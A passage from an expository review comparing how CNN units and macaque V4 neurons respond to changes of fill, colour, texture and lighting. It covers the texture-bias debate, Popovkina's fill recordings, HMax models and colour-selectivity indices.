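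The poor result for outlines has several possible causes. VGG-19 put "envelope" among its top five choices for 19 of 40 drawings in a separate set of outlines, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. Other answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that the network sometimes treated the line itself as the object. Under either explanation, the curve detectors in the earlier layers could still have responded to the outlines.

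Removing properties in stages lowers accuracy more gradually. Baker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, in which networks correctly named 80% to 90% of a set of coloured drawings. They named about 70% without colour and about 40% when shown only black silhouettes. The last step removes both shading and all the lines inside the object, so the 30-point drop can't be attributed to either alone.

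To find out what kind of shape information was left, Baker and colleagues also cut six silhouettes into parts and rearranged them, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still put the right label among its first five choices for five of the six, although people who saw the pictures for one second named only 23% of them. In a second version, which kept the overall form but gave it a jagged edge, people recognised the objects easily and VGG-19 failed. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, describes this as access to local contour features but apparently not to global shape. That fits what is known about single units, since a curve detector responds to a short stretch of boundary and carries no information about the rest of the object.

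### Greyscale images and swapped colours

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four networks on 160 pictures of objects against white backgrounds. The networks recognised greyscale copies about as well as the colour originals, but did much worse with silhouettes and worse still with edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly in colour, so the pictures were easy and a network could lose some evidence and still give the right answer.

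Results differ on other image collections. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) compared networks' accuracy on original photographs, greyscale copies and copies with swapped colour channels, which could turn strawberries blue. Accuracy was highest on the originals and lowest on the copies with swapped channels. The losses were larger for a collection of 200 bird species than for one of pet breeds, and varied more between collections than between network designs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet depended less on colour than networks trained from scratch, and randomly changing colours during training reduced the dependence further.

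Since greyscale copies do not isolate hue, a small loss on them can understate how much a network relies on colour.

### The dispute about texture bias

Silhouettes and edge drawings look very different from the photographs that networks learn from, so poor results might reflect the unfamiliar style rather than the missing texture. Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted how often answers matched the shape and how often they matched the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

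People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the design in which Cammarata and colleagues found their curve detectors. Its answers followed texture more than twice as often as shape, even though the same design contains units that "largely" ignore texture.

The preference for texture over shape comes more from training than from the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

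Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since questioned what the mixed images measure. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that the transferred "texture" includes colour and pieces of local shape, and covers the background as well as the object. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking silhouette icons for each category, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

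They instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape, smoothed surfaces with a filter that largely preserves edges, and converted images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
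|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. But the comparison between columns is hard to interpret, because shuffling 36 pieces may damage an image more than smoothing does. The researchers acknowledge that the cuts between pieces can themselves affect a network.

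Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from any of the tested networks. They then computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

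damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. They compared blurred images with similarly damaged images that had been stretched out of shape. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The matching may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They stretched images instead of shuffling them, and used an ordinary blur, which weakens edges along with texture. At the settings they chose for a preliminary test, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse on the blurred images. The result also depends on which measurements are used for J.

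In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise how Geirhos and colleagues calculate a network's preference for shape or texture. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80% for shape, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. With all 1,000 labels allowed, convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, using categories that people easily recognise by shape or by texture. They scored each picture by how high the network ranked the right label. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the mixed images.

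A value near one half means that ResNet-50 handled both kinds of picture about equally well. It doesn't predict which cue the network would follow in a picture that contained both, because the shapes and textures came from different categories and never competed. In tests with such mixed images, networks trained on photographs still tend to follow texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this tendency in standard networks on a new set of mixed images, and a marked shift towards shape in networks also trained with language.

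The studies thus disagree about texture partly because they measure different things, but they agree fairly well about colour. In the preliminary test by Jiang and colleagues, all ten networks lost less accuracy when images were turned greyscale than when they were blurred or stretched, and the five convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on greyscale images on average. This holds for networks trained on everyday photographs, but Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images, such as stained tissue, lost much more when the colour was removed, and that networks for satellite images relied heavily on texture.

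### Why units and classifications can disagree

A classification depends on many units and on the weights that combine them, so the texture results are not evidence against shape detectors that ignore texture, nor are the greyscale results evidence for detectors that ignore colour.

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. One unit has an activation of 10 for a cat's outline, whatever the surface looks like. Another has an activation of 8 for elephant skin and 0 for a plain surface. If the "cat" score is the first activation and the "elephant" score is twice the second, the scores are 10 and 16, and the network classifies the picture as an elephant. If the experimenter replaces the skin with plain grey, the scores become 10 and 0, and the network classifies it as a cat. Changing only the texture changes the classification, even though the shape unit's activation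 stays at 10.

A network may contain shape information that has little influence on its answers because other information outweighs it, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about mixed images, citing earlier studies that found shape information in intermediate layers. In a recent example, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to separate objects from their backgrounds. In several vision transformers, the probes worked just as well after the researchers had randomised the textures. The probes read many units together, so the finding shows that the information is available in a layer, not that any one unit ignores texture.

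Conversely, a network can give red and blue cups the same label even if many of its units respond differently to them, because a later layer can add up units with opposite colour preferences. The label may also stay the same when its score changes. If removing the colour lowers the score for "cup" from 20 to 12 while the next-best label stays at 8, the answer is still "cup". Accuracy on greyscale images can therefore stay above 90% even if many units respond quite differently to them than to colour images.

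Baker and colleagues' silhouettes could show where in a network the dependence arises. An experimenter could run the 160 images (40 shapes in four versions) through VGG-19 and record the units in every layer as well as the final answers. If the early shape detectors ranked the shapes in the same order in all four versions, the fall from 20 correct answers to 3 would have to come from other units or later layers. If the order changed when the silhouettes became white or lost their fill, the detectors would be at least part of the cause.

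## Filled, outlined and coloured shapes in monkey neurons

The silhouette experiments changed a shape's fill and colour but recorded only the network's final outputs. Physiologists have made similar changes while recording from single cells in V4. The most direct test of fill is in Popovkina's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes*, whose results Popovkina, Bair and Pasupathy published as a journal article in 2019. Most of the cells responded differently to a filled shape and its outline.

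### Filled shapes and their outlines

Popovkina used the same 362 combinations of shape and rotation that Pospisil and colleagues showed to AlexNet. Each had a filled version and an outlined version with the same boundary. The outline was 2 to 4 pixels wide, and its interior matched the grey background. Both versions had a colour and brightness that made the cell under study respond well, and both fitted inside its receptive field. Two macaques looked at a small dot while the shapes appeared in random order for 300 milliseconds each. Every image appeared at least three times, with a median of five.

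The recordings cover 43 cells. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, which reanalyses the recordings, reports that 7 cells came from one monkey and 36 from the other, so the results come mostly from one animal.

Popovkina summarised each cell with two numbers. The correlation between the cell's responses to the filled and outlined versions shows whether it kept its shape preferences. The relative response range, ρ, is the spread of its responses to outlines divided by the spread for filled shapes, where spread is the average distance from the mean. In the earlier four-shape example, neuron A kept its preferences but has a ρ of 0.5, while neuron B reversed them and has a ρ of 1. Neither number can replace the other, as four of the real cells also show.

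| | Correlation | ρ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | Same preferences for both, weaker for outlines |
| Cell 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Selective among filled shapes, weak for outlines |
| Cell 3 | 0.12 | 2.67 | Selective among outlines, weak for filled shapes |
| Cell 4 | 0.15 | 0.99 | Strong for both, with different preferences |

Cell 1 responded most to shapes with a concavity on the right, whether they were filled or outlined. Like neuron A, it fails the strict test but passes the weaker one. Few cells resembled it; the median correlation was 0.16, and only four cells exceeded 0.5.

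Popovkina counted the eight cells (19%) with a correlation above 0.4 as invariant. Of the other 35, 19 had a clearly larger range for filled shapes (ρ below 0.7), six had a clearly larger range for outlines (ρ of at least 1.4), and ten had similar ranges for both. Those ten mostly responded to every shape without much preference, so their low correlations are weak evidence on whether fill alters a preference. Popovkina calls the cut-offs arbitrary, and "invariant" is a loose label for the eight cells, since their ρ went as low as 0.46.

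An outline has far fewer painted pixels than a filled shape, so a cell might prefer filled shapes simply because they are brighter overall. To check this, Popovkina doubled the line width of the outlines for 20 cells. Responses to outlines grew significantly relative to responses to filled shapes in only two of those cells. This makes a simple preference for more painted pixels less likely, but the test covers a small part of the range. The ordinary outlines had 3% to 19% as many painted pixels as the largest filled circle, and doubling a thin line still leaves most of a large shape empty.

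Preference also varied with the location of a cell's receptive field. All cells with receptive fields more than 4 degrees from the centre of gaze had a ρ below 0.59, whereas cells nearer the centre included both kinds of preference. Popovkina connects this with a general preference for coarser patterns away from the centre of gaze, because a filled shape has more coarse structure than its outline.

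Cells that tolerated a change of fill did not necessarily tolerate other changes. Popovkina measured the colour and brightness preferences of six of the eight fill-invariant cells in detail, and five of them responded differently depending on the shape's luminance contrast with the background. Even if a unit tolerates changes of fill, experimenters therefore still need to test brightness separately.

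### Shape preferences in two colours

Colour appeared to disturb shape preferences less than fill did, judging by the numbers alone. Bushnell and Pasupathy (2012), in *Shape encoding consistency across colors in primate V4*, tested each cell with flat shapes in two colours. They chose colours that looked different and produced reliable but different responses in that cell. The cells were therefore unlikely to pass the strict test, and the experiment measured only whether each cell's ranking of the shapes was consistent across the two colours.

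The correlations between the two colours ranged from −0.03 to 0.93, with a median of 0.54. Among cells that were selective for shape, the median was 0.63. The correlation did not depend on how far apart the two colours were or on how strongly the cell was tuned to colour. So a cell can respond much more to red than to blue and still prefer the same shapes in both.

Two colours are a small sample, and any colour that a cell hardly responded to would have been excluded. Brightness also matters, because a test that used only colours brighter than the background would miss the images that some V4 cells respond to best. In *Equiluminance Cells in Visual Cortical Area V4*, Bushnell, Harding and colleagues found that about 22% of V4 cells respond selectively to coloured shapes that match the background in luminance, whereas most visual cells respond least when luminance contrast is low.

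### What noise does to a correlation

The gap between the median of 0.54 for colour and the median of 0.16 for fill may overstate how much better V4 cells tolerate a change of colour. A brain cell fires a different number of spikes each time it sees the same picture, and averaging over a few repeats removes only some of this variation. Bushnell and Pasupathy found that estimates from fewer than ten repeats substantially understated consistency, and Popovkina's median was five repeats.

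The size of the error follows from how a correlation works. Noise in one list of responses is unrelated to noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to their covariance. It does add to the variance of each list, and the correlation divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances. The measured correlation is therefore roughly

measured r = true r × √(R₁R₂), with R = V / (V + N/n)

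Here V is the variance of the cell's true mean responses across shapes, N is the variance between repeats of the same image and n is the number of repeats. The reliability R is calculated separately for each list.

The table gives the expected measured correlation for two hypothetical cells, each with a true correlation of exactly 1. Each cell fires six spikes on average for a filled shape. Its true means vary across shapes with a variance of 2, and its spike counts vary between repeats with a variance equal to the mean, as they would if the spikes came at random.

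| Repeats | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline responses as strong as filled | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Outline responses one fifth as strong | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

With five repeats, a cell that responded to every outline exactly one-fifth as strongly as to the matching filled shape would score right at Popovkina's threshold for invariance. About half of such cells would fall below the threshold and count as fill-preferring, even though fill never changed the order of their shape preferences. The 19% share of invariant cells is therefore probably an underestimate.

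The evidence that the cells prefer one kind of fill is stronger. Noise widens the spread of both lists, which usually pulls ρ towards 1. In the one-fifth example, the true ratio of the standard deviations is 0.2, but the expected ratio with five repeats is about 0.32. So noise tends to make the difference in range between filled and outlined shapes look smaller, and it is unlikely to have produced the large differences that Popovkina found.

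Researchers can estimate how much noise lowers a correlation by averaging a cell's responses to each image over half the repeats and correlating those averages with the averages from the other half. If that correlation is only 0.3, a correlation of 0.2 between responses to filled and outlined shapes indicates much more similar shape preferences than 0.2 would in a cell with little noise.

### A model that was too indifferent

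Popovkina compared the recordings with a model of V4 that Cadieu and colleagues proposed in 2007. The model belongs to the HMax (hierarchical max) family, in which some stages add up signals to detect a pattern and others take the largest of several signals to tolerate changes.

The model starts with Gabor filters in four orientations and six sizes. The next stage takes the largest response over nearby positions, two similar sizes and two filters with opposite signs. Since the larger of z and −z is |z|, this stage discards polarity, as InceptionV1's complex Gabors do. It produces 116 signals, one for each of four orientations at 29 places. The third stage takes a weighted sum of between 2 and 25 of these signals, which serves as a template for a piece of boundary. The last stage takes the largest response among nine shifted copies of the template, so the output changes little when the shape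 moves.

Popovkina fitted the model to each cell's responses to filled shapes and used it to predict the responses to outlines. The predicted correlation between the two sets of responses averaged 0.85, compared with 0.23 in the recordings. For cell 1, the model predicted a correlation of 0.87, close to the measured 0.91. But it also predicted a slightly larger response range for outlines than for filled shapes, when the measured range for outlines was only 59% of that for filled shapes.

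Fitting the model to both kinds of shape at once still did not make it match the recordings. Its correlation was 0.69 for cell 2 and 0.71 for cell 3, whose recorded values were 0.25 and 0.12. Noise explains part of this gap, because the recordings contain it and the model's outputs do not. The model's failure to match ρ is better evidence against it. For many cells that responded weakly to outlines, the model's range for outlines was still too large, and noise in the recordings would have reduced that discrepancy.

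#### Keeping the polarity

Popovkina's oriented edge polarity model no longer combines filters of opposite sign, which doubles the signals available to the templates from 116 to 232. The table shows why this helps at the left side of a white shape on black. Reading from left to right, the outlined shape has an extra edge there, from light back to dark, that the filled shape lacks.

| Signal near the left boundary | Filled | Outlined |
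|---|---|---|
| Dark to light | 1 | 1 |
| Light to dark | 0 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 |

The original template receives only the bottom row, so it responds identically to the two versions. With separate signals, a template that subtracts "light to dark" from "dark to light" gives 1 for the filled shape and 0 for the outline. A template that uses only "light to dark" gives 0 for the filled shape and 1 for the outline, like a cell that prefers outlines.

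#### Adding a signal for the interior

Popovkina's unoriented interior fill model keeps the polarity pooling and adds 29 signals from round filters, which compare the brightness of a central spot with its surroundings. A template can then combine a piece of boundary with evidence about the surface beside it. A positive weight on the surface evidence favours filled shapes, and a negative weight favours outlines.

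Both changes improved the fit significantly across the 43 cells, and the round filters did slightly better. The templates in the repaired models used a median of 19 signals, compared with 22 in the original, so the improvement did not come from using more signals at once.

The two repairs account for different findings. Some V4 cells prefer shapes lighter than the background and others prefer darker ones. The model that keeps polarity can reproduce these preferences, but the one with round filters can't, because it drops the sign of those filters' responses too. The round filters are better at showing which side of a contour belongs to the object. *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020) describes a cell that responded strongly to a notch on the right of a shape but weakly to a bump on the left with an identical contour, even when the contrast was reversed.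 Polarity distinguishes the notch from the bump only if the object is always lighter or always darker than its background. A sign-free filter that covers the object's interior could distinguish them whether the object is lighter or darker. Popovkina suggests that V4 may use both strategies.

Polarity pooling may still not be the cause of the original model's failure. The model's filters covered spatial frequencies only from 1.0 to 1.9 cycles per degree, less than a factor of two. When Popovkina added coarser oriented filters, the results were similar to those of the two repairs. Coarse filters respond differently to a filled region and a thin line even after the sign is discarded, as the wide filter did in the earlier one-row example. The recordings show that the templates need more information about the interior, but several kinds of early filter can provide it.

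### Five kinds of fill

If a neuron responds differently to a filled shape and its outline, the cause could be the missing fill or the extra edge inside the line. *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Washington, used five versions of each shape to separate such explanations: a solid fill, a blurred inner fill, a heavily blurred inner fill, a double outline and a single outline. The study used 73 combinations of shape and rotation and recorded from 154 cells in one macaque, which looked at the images without performing a task.

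The double outline has a second line inside the first, which places part of the drawing nearer the middle of the receptive field but leaves the surface unfilled. A cell that responds to whatever lies near the middle should respond as if the shape were filled, and a cell that responds to the boundary should respond as if it were a single outline. In a test that compared only filled shapes with single outlines, both cells could appear to prefer filled shapes. Most of the cells that were selective for fill responded more similarly to the double and single outlines than to the double outline and any filled version. A substantial minority did the opposite, so some cells that appear to prefer fill may instead be responding to whatever is drawn near the middle of the receptive field.

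Blurring can help show why some cells respond weakly to outlines. In a blurred shape, the paint changes gradually inside the boundary, so some remains there without the sharp inner edge of an outline. A cell that responds weakly to outlines because of that extra edge should respond well to both blurred versions, while a cell that needs a uniformly painted surface should respond less as the blur increases. The cells that preferred filled shapes responded most to the solid and lightly blurred versions, which fits a need for a fairly solid surface better than a weaker response caused only by the inner edge.

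However, Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018) found V4 cells tuned to the blur of an object's boundary as well as to its shape. Size, brightness and curvature did not explain the blur tuning. A cell tuned to moderately soft edges could respond more strongly to the lightly blurred version for that reason alone.

#### How many cells depended on fill

Of the 154 cells, 69 (44.8%) met the thesis's criteria for selectivity among fill types. Thirty-three of these preferred filled shapes, 27 preferred outlines and nine fell into neither group. This split is much more even than Popovkina's 19 to six. The studies used different criteria, and receptive field location may also have contributed, since Popovkina found outline-preferring cells only near the centre of gaze.

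Five versions make ten pairs, and the thesis correlated each fill-selective cell's responses across the shapes for every pair. The results divided the cells into three groups:

| Pairs with significantly consistent shape preferences | Cells | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24 | 34.8% |
| Some | 27 | 39.1% |
| None | 18 | 26.1% |

A third of the cells that responded differently to different fills still showed related shape preferences under every fill. These cells resemble neuron A more than neuron B.

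With 73 images, a correlation of only about 0.23 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a significant correlation can still be weak. The preferences overlapped but were far from identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.346 between filled and outlined versions and 0.324 between versions in the same category. Squaring the larger figure gives 0.12, so the ranks under one fill accounted for only about 12% of the variance in the ranks under another.

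Noise lowers both figures, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either alone. If losing the fill disrupted shape preferences more than a milder change to the interior did, the figure across categories should be clearly lower than the other. It was slightly higher, a difference that was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but too small to matter much.

The thesis interprets the many cells at the two extremes as a sign of two functionally distinct populations, but noise could also explain them. A cell with weak shape preferences or few spikes could fail all ten comparisons even if fill has no effect on its preferences, while a cell with strong preferences could pass them all. Bushnell and Pasupathy likewise found that the cells most selective for shape were the most consistent across colours. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing cells with equally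 reliable responses.

The percentages also leave out the other 85 cells, which did not meet the criteria for fill selectivity. These would include any cell that responded equally to all five versions, and probably cells that did not distinguish between shapes. The 34.8% is a share of the cells that fill affected, so it does not measure the share of V4 cells that keep their shape preferences.

### From paint to surfaces

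The review *Object shape and surface properties are jointly encoded* (Pasupathy, Kim and Popovkina, 2019) shows the responses of three V4 cells to shapes with different surface textures. One cell was selective for shape but not texture, another for texture but not shape, and the third for both. In all three, the response was roughly the product of a shape factor and a texture factor, which is the separable pattern g(s)h(c). However, three chosen examples can't show how common this pattern is.

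Shading is harder to separate from shape. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, recorded V4 responses to eight solid shapes lit from above, below, left and right. The cells were broadly selective for both shape and light direction, and these two selectivities were correlated. The cells had no preferred light direction as a group, but individual cells can still be sensitive to direction because differing preferences can cancel out across the group.

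Testing contours, textures and lighting on the same cell takes more images than a recording session allows. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes Using Deep Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead experimented on a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict the brain's responses. They trained it on recordings from three macaques viewing natural photographs. A camera recorded calcium signals, which rise with neural activity, across the surface of V4. The model predicts the average activity of squares of cortex 90 micrometres on a side.

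Bian and colleagues showed the model flat shapes, textures and about 30,000 rendered images of solid objects. They compared the solids with flat versions that had the same outline, including some with random noise or blobs inside. Their index for a preference between the two is

(best solid response − best flat response) / larger of the two

A square with a best response of 10 to solids and 8 to flat shapes scores 0.2. Bian and colleagues found that squares that preferred drawn contours to textures also tended to prefer solid surfaces, whether shading or texture revealed the solid form, while squares that preferred textures tended to prefer flat surfaces. They propose that separate groups of cells in V4 represent geometrical shape and surface appearance.

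If that is right, a square can prefer contours and still be sensitive to what is inside them. The same squares responded more when the shading inside an outline suggested a solid form. Their responses may not depend on which texture or lamp reveals the form, but the index can't establish that. In the version with five directions of light, the index uses only the best response, so a square that responded to one direction would score the same as one that responded equally to all five.

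The results are also predictions for patches of cortex, each containing many cells whose preferences may cancel out. And the model learned from photographs, so its responses to flat shapes on blank backgrounds depend on how well it extrapolates. Confirming the results would require recordings from real cells.

### What carries over to artificial units

The designs could be used on monkey neurons almost unchanged. An experimenter could show 3b:379 curves in all five fill types and compute the same correlations and response ranges. The double outline would be especially useful for showing whether a weak response to an outline comes from the empty surface or from missing paint at a particular place in the receptive field.

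Recordings from neurons are noisy, but a trained network normally gives the same activation every time it processes the same image, so one presentation is enough and the correlation over a set of images is exact. In a V4 cell, noise might lower the correlation to 0.4 even if the cell's preference is perfectly preserved. In a network unit, a correlation of 0.4 means that the unit's pattern of responses has really changed, so Popovkina's threshold would be far too lenient. Significance tests also lose their usual purpose, because even a tiny difference between a unit's responses to two images is real. Researchers instead need to check whether the difference is large enough to matter and whether it persists when the shape moves by a pixel. The second check is necessary because curve detectors are fragile.

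Being able to show every combination of shape, fill and colour is just as valuable. Popovkina drew both the filled and outlined shapes in a colour that suited the cell, so the recordings don't show what removing the fill does in other colours. Combining the 362 shapes with five fills, six colour pairs and two polarities would take 21,720 images. At half a second per image, including the blank interval, ten repeats would take about 30 hours, much longer than an experimenter can usually record from a single cell. A network can process the images in minutes.

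The finding that 19 of 43 V4 cells favoured filled shapes gives no reason to expect the same proportion in a layer of InceptionV1, whose units developed through different training. Some influences on V4 cells also have no counterpart in such a network. For example, V4 cells come to prefer filled shapes away from the centre of gaze, but a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so its units cannot develop a similar preference towards the edge of the image.

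The monkey's task also affects its cells' responses. In another experiment in the dissertation, Popovkina recorded 83 V4 cells while monkeys either just looked at coloured shapes or judged whether two shapes matched. In most cells, the change in response between the two tasks depended on the image's shape and colour. A cell's tolerance of colour may therefore differ between tasks, whereas an image classifier with fixed weights has only one set of responses to measure.

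The HMax model's polarity pooling seemed to imply that V4 cells would ignore fill, but most of them didn't. InceptionV1's complex Gabors also pool polarity, but later units can combine their output with that of other units in the same layer. A curve detector could therefore receive polarity-free edges from the complex Gabors and still depend on fill through its other inputs, so it still needs to be tested with an outline even if the pooling step is found in the weights.

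## Varying colour and lighting in rendered images

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional model, its surface colour, a camera position and the lighting. It gives experimenters the same control over solid objects that a drawing program gives over flat curves. For example, they can render the same chair in a hundred colours while keeping its shape, the camera and the lighting fixed.

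### Splitting the variation among factors

When two factors vary, the experimenter can render every combination and divide the resulting variation between them. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, did this for several image classifiers. Suppose the factors are shape s and colour c, and f̄ is a unit's average activation over all the images. Averaging over every colour, for one shape at a time, gives the part of the response that depends on shape alone. Averaging over every shape gives the part that depends on colour alone. Whatever remains is the residual Δ:

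f(s, c) = f̄ + F₁(s) + F₂(c) + Δ(s, c)

Because the images cover every combination, the three parts are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of f. Dividing each variance by the total gives each part's share. For a whole layer, Aubry and Russell add up the variances of all the units before dividing.

In the earlier four-shape example, with fill in place of colour, the shares are:

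| | Shape | Fill | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (outlines halve the response) | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Neuron B (outlines reverse the preferences) | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Neuron C (outlines add 2 to the response) | 94% | 6% | 0% |

C has no residual because its response is an exact sum, while A has a small one because its response is a product. B's fill share is zero because its average response is the same for filled and outlined shapes, and the reversal of its preferences appears entirely in the residual. A small share for a cosmetic property is therefore evidence of invariance only if the residual is also small.

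A large residual can also come from a good shape detector. If squares of every colour are shown on backgrounds of every colour, a unit that outputs 1 when the two colours differ and 0 when they match has the same average output for each square colour and for each background colour. Both colour shares are therefore zero and the residual is 100%, although the unit responds identically to every visible square. Aubry and Russell tested three networks on coloured squares of this kind and found residuals of 36% to 43% in FC7, the last layer before classification. Some of that may come from units that respond to the edge between the two colours, but the shares alone aren't enough to determine how much.

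### Colour in the deeper layers

The three networks were AlexNet, a network with the same design trained to recognise places, and VGG CNN-S, an early relative of VGG-16. All are now old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest of its kind. Aubry and Russell collected 2,896 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. They rendered front views with matte surfaces and varied the colour of either the object or the background, using 125 colours evenly spaced in red, green and blue values. The other factor was "style", meaning which model in a category was shown, which is largely a difference in shape. The table gives the share of the variance that colour accounted for in the last convolutional layer (after pooling) and in FC7.

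| | Last convolutional layer | FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour, AlexNet | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| Object colour, VGG CNN-S | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Object colour, places network | 23.4% | 34.9% |
| Background colour, AlexNet | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Background colour, VGG CNN-S | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| Background colour, places network | 24.3% | 35.1% |

An object's colour mattered at least as much in FC7 as in the earlier layer. But the share due to viewpoint changes, averaged over rotation, position and size, fell from 26.4% to 15.6% in AlexNet and from 21.2% to 12.3% in VGG CNN-S. So the networks became less sensitive to an object's position and orientation, but not to its colour. The places network was the most sensitive to background colour, which makes sense if colour helps to tell a beach from a forest.

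Colour's share of the variance depends on what else varies in the images. Background colour accounted for 39.9% of the variance in AlexNet's FC7 when the foreground was a plain square, where only colour varied, but 14.4% when the foreground was one of hundreds of models. Using 125 colours from the whole range also increases colour's share, since most real sofas come in a narrower range of colours. The figures are better for comparing layers and networks than for stating how much colour matters in general.

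The layer-level figures also don't show how individual units behave. Suppose a layer has 100 units with equal variance, and colour accounts for 24% of the total. It could be that 24 units respond only to colour and the other 76 ignore it, or that colour accounts for 24% of the variance in every unit. About three quarters of the units are invariant to colour in the first case, but none are in the second.

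### Training detectors on grey objects

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?*, tested whether removing colour or texture from the training images hurts a classifier that reads AlexNet's FC7 layer. They rendered objects, recorded the FC7 activations, trained a linear classifier on them for each category, and tested the classifiers on real photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard object detection benchmark. They reasoned that if FC7 ignores texture, a textureless cat and a furry one should produce similar activations, so a classifier trained on the first should recognise the second.

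They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks correct detections above false ones. The results below come from an AlexNet fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs.

| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Real textures on real backgrounds, both in colour | 28.9% |
| Real textures in colour on greyscale backgrounds | 31.2% |
| Real textures in colour on white | 31.2% |
| Plain grey objects on white | 30.1% |

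On colour backgrounds, plain grey objects worked slightly better than fully textured ones. Removing half of the 3D models lowered the result from 28.9% to 23.5%, so variety of shape mattered more than realistic surfaces. Peng and colleagues conclude that the network is invariant to the colour and texture of objects and backgrounds.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Like the probes used on vision transformers, each classifier combines many units and can succeed even if some of them depend on colour. For example, a unit that responds to ginger fur does not respond to any of the grey training images, so the classifier gives it no weight. The result is compatible with the large colour shares that Aubry and Russell measured in the same layer of the original AlexNet.

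### Colour-selectivity indices for single units

Results for single units come mostly from indices that summarise each unit's dependence on colour as one number. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) computed such an index for VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers. Their index uses only the colours of the patches that excite a unit, whereas the index applied to CLIP measures how activations change when patches turn grey.

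They first collect up to 100 photograph patches that activate the unit most strongly and average them, giving more weight to stronger activations. The result is a blurry picture of whatever the patches have in common. They then describe the colour of each pixel in that picture by three coordinates, one for intensity and two for opposed pairs of colours, and find the direction v along which the colours vary most. The index is the angle between v and the intensity axis b, divided by 90 degrees:

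index = arccos(b·v / (|b||v|)) / 90°

If the picture varies only in intensity, v lies along b and the index is 0. If it varies in colour but not in intensity, the angle is 90 degrees and the index is 1. If intensity and one colour coordinate rise by equal amounts, the angle is 45 degrees and the index is 0.5.

By this measure, about 40% of the units in the first layer of VGG-M are colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers, so most units in every layer have a low index. But VGG-M as a whole depended heavily on colour. On a set of ImageNet photographs, its first choice was right 72.5% of the time in colour and 48.9% in greyscale, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. The convolutional networks that Jiang and colleagues tested kept over 90% of theirs on average.

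A unit can have a low index and still depend on colour. For example, a unit might respond to any curve with contrasting colours on its two sides, but not to a grey curve. Its top patches would show red on green, blue on yellow and so on. Their average would be greyish, so the index would be low. The preference for contrasting hues in the feature visualizations of 3b:379 is a milder case.

A high index can also mislead, because the patches come from photographs. VGG-M has a ladybird-selective unit in its fifth layer. A unit that detected only the ladybird's round, spotted shape would still have mostly red top patches. Rafegas and colleagues found that the colours their units preferred coincided with colours common in ImageNet. The units may have learned those colours, or the index may partly reflect how common they are in the photographs. Rendering the same ladybird in red, blue and grey would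 separate the two explanations.

### Sweeping hue around the colour circle

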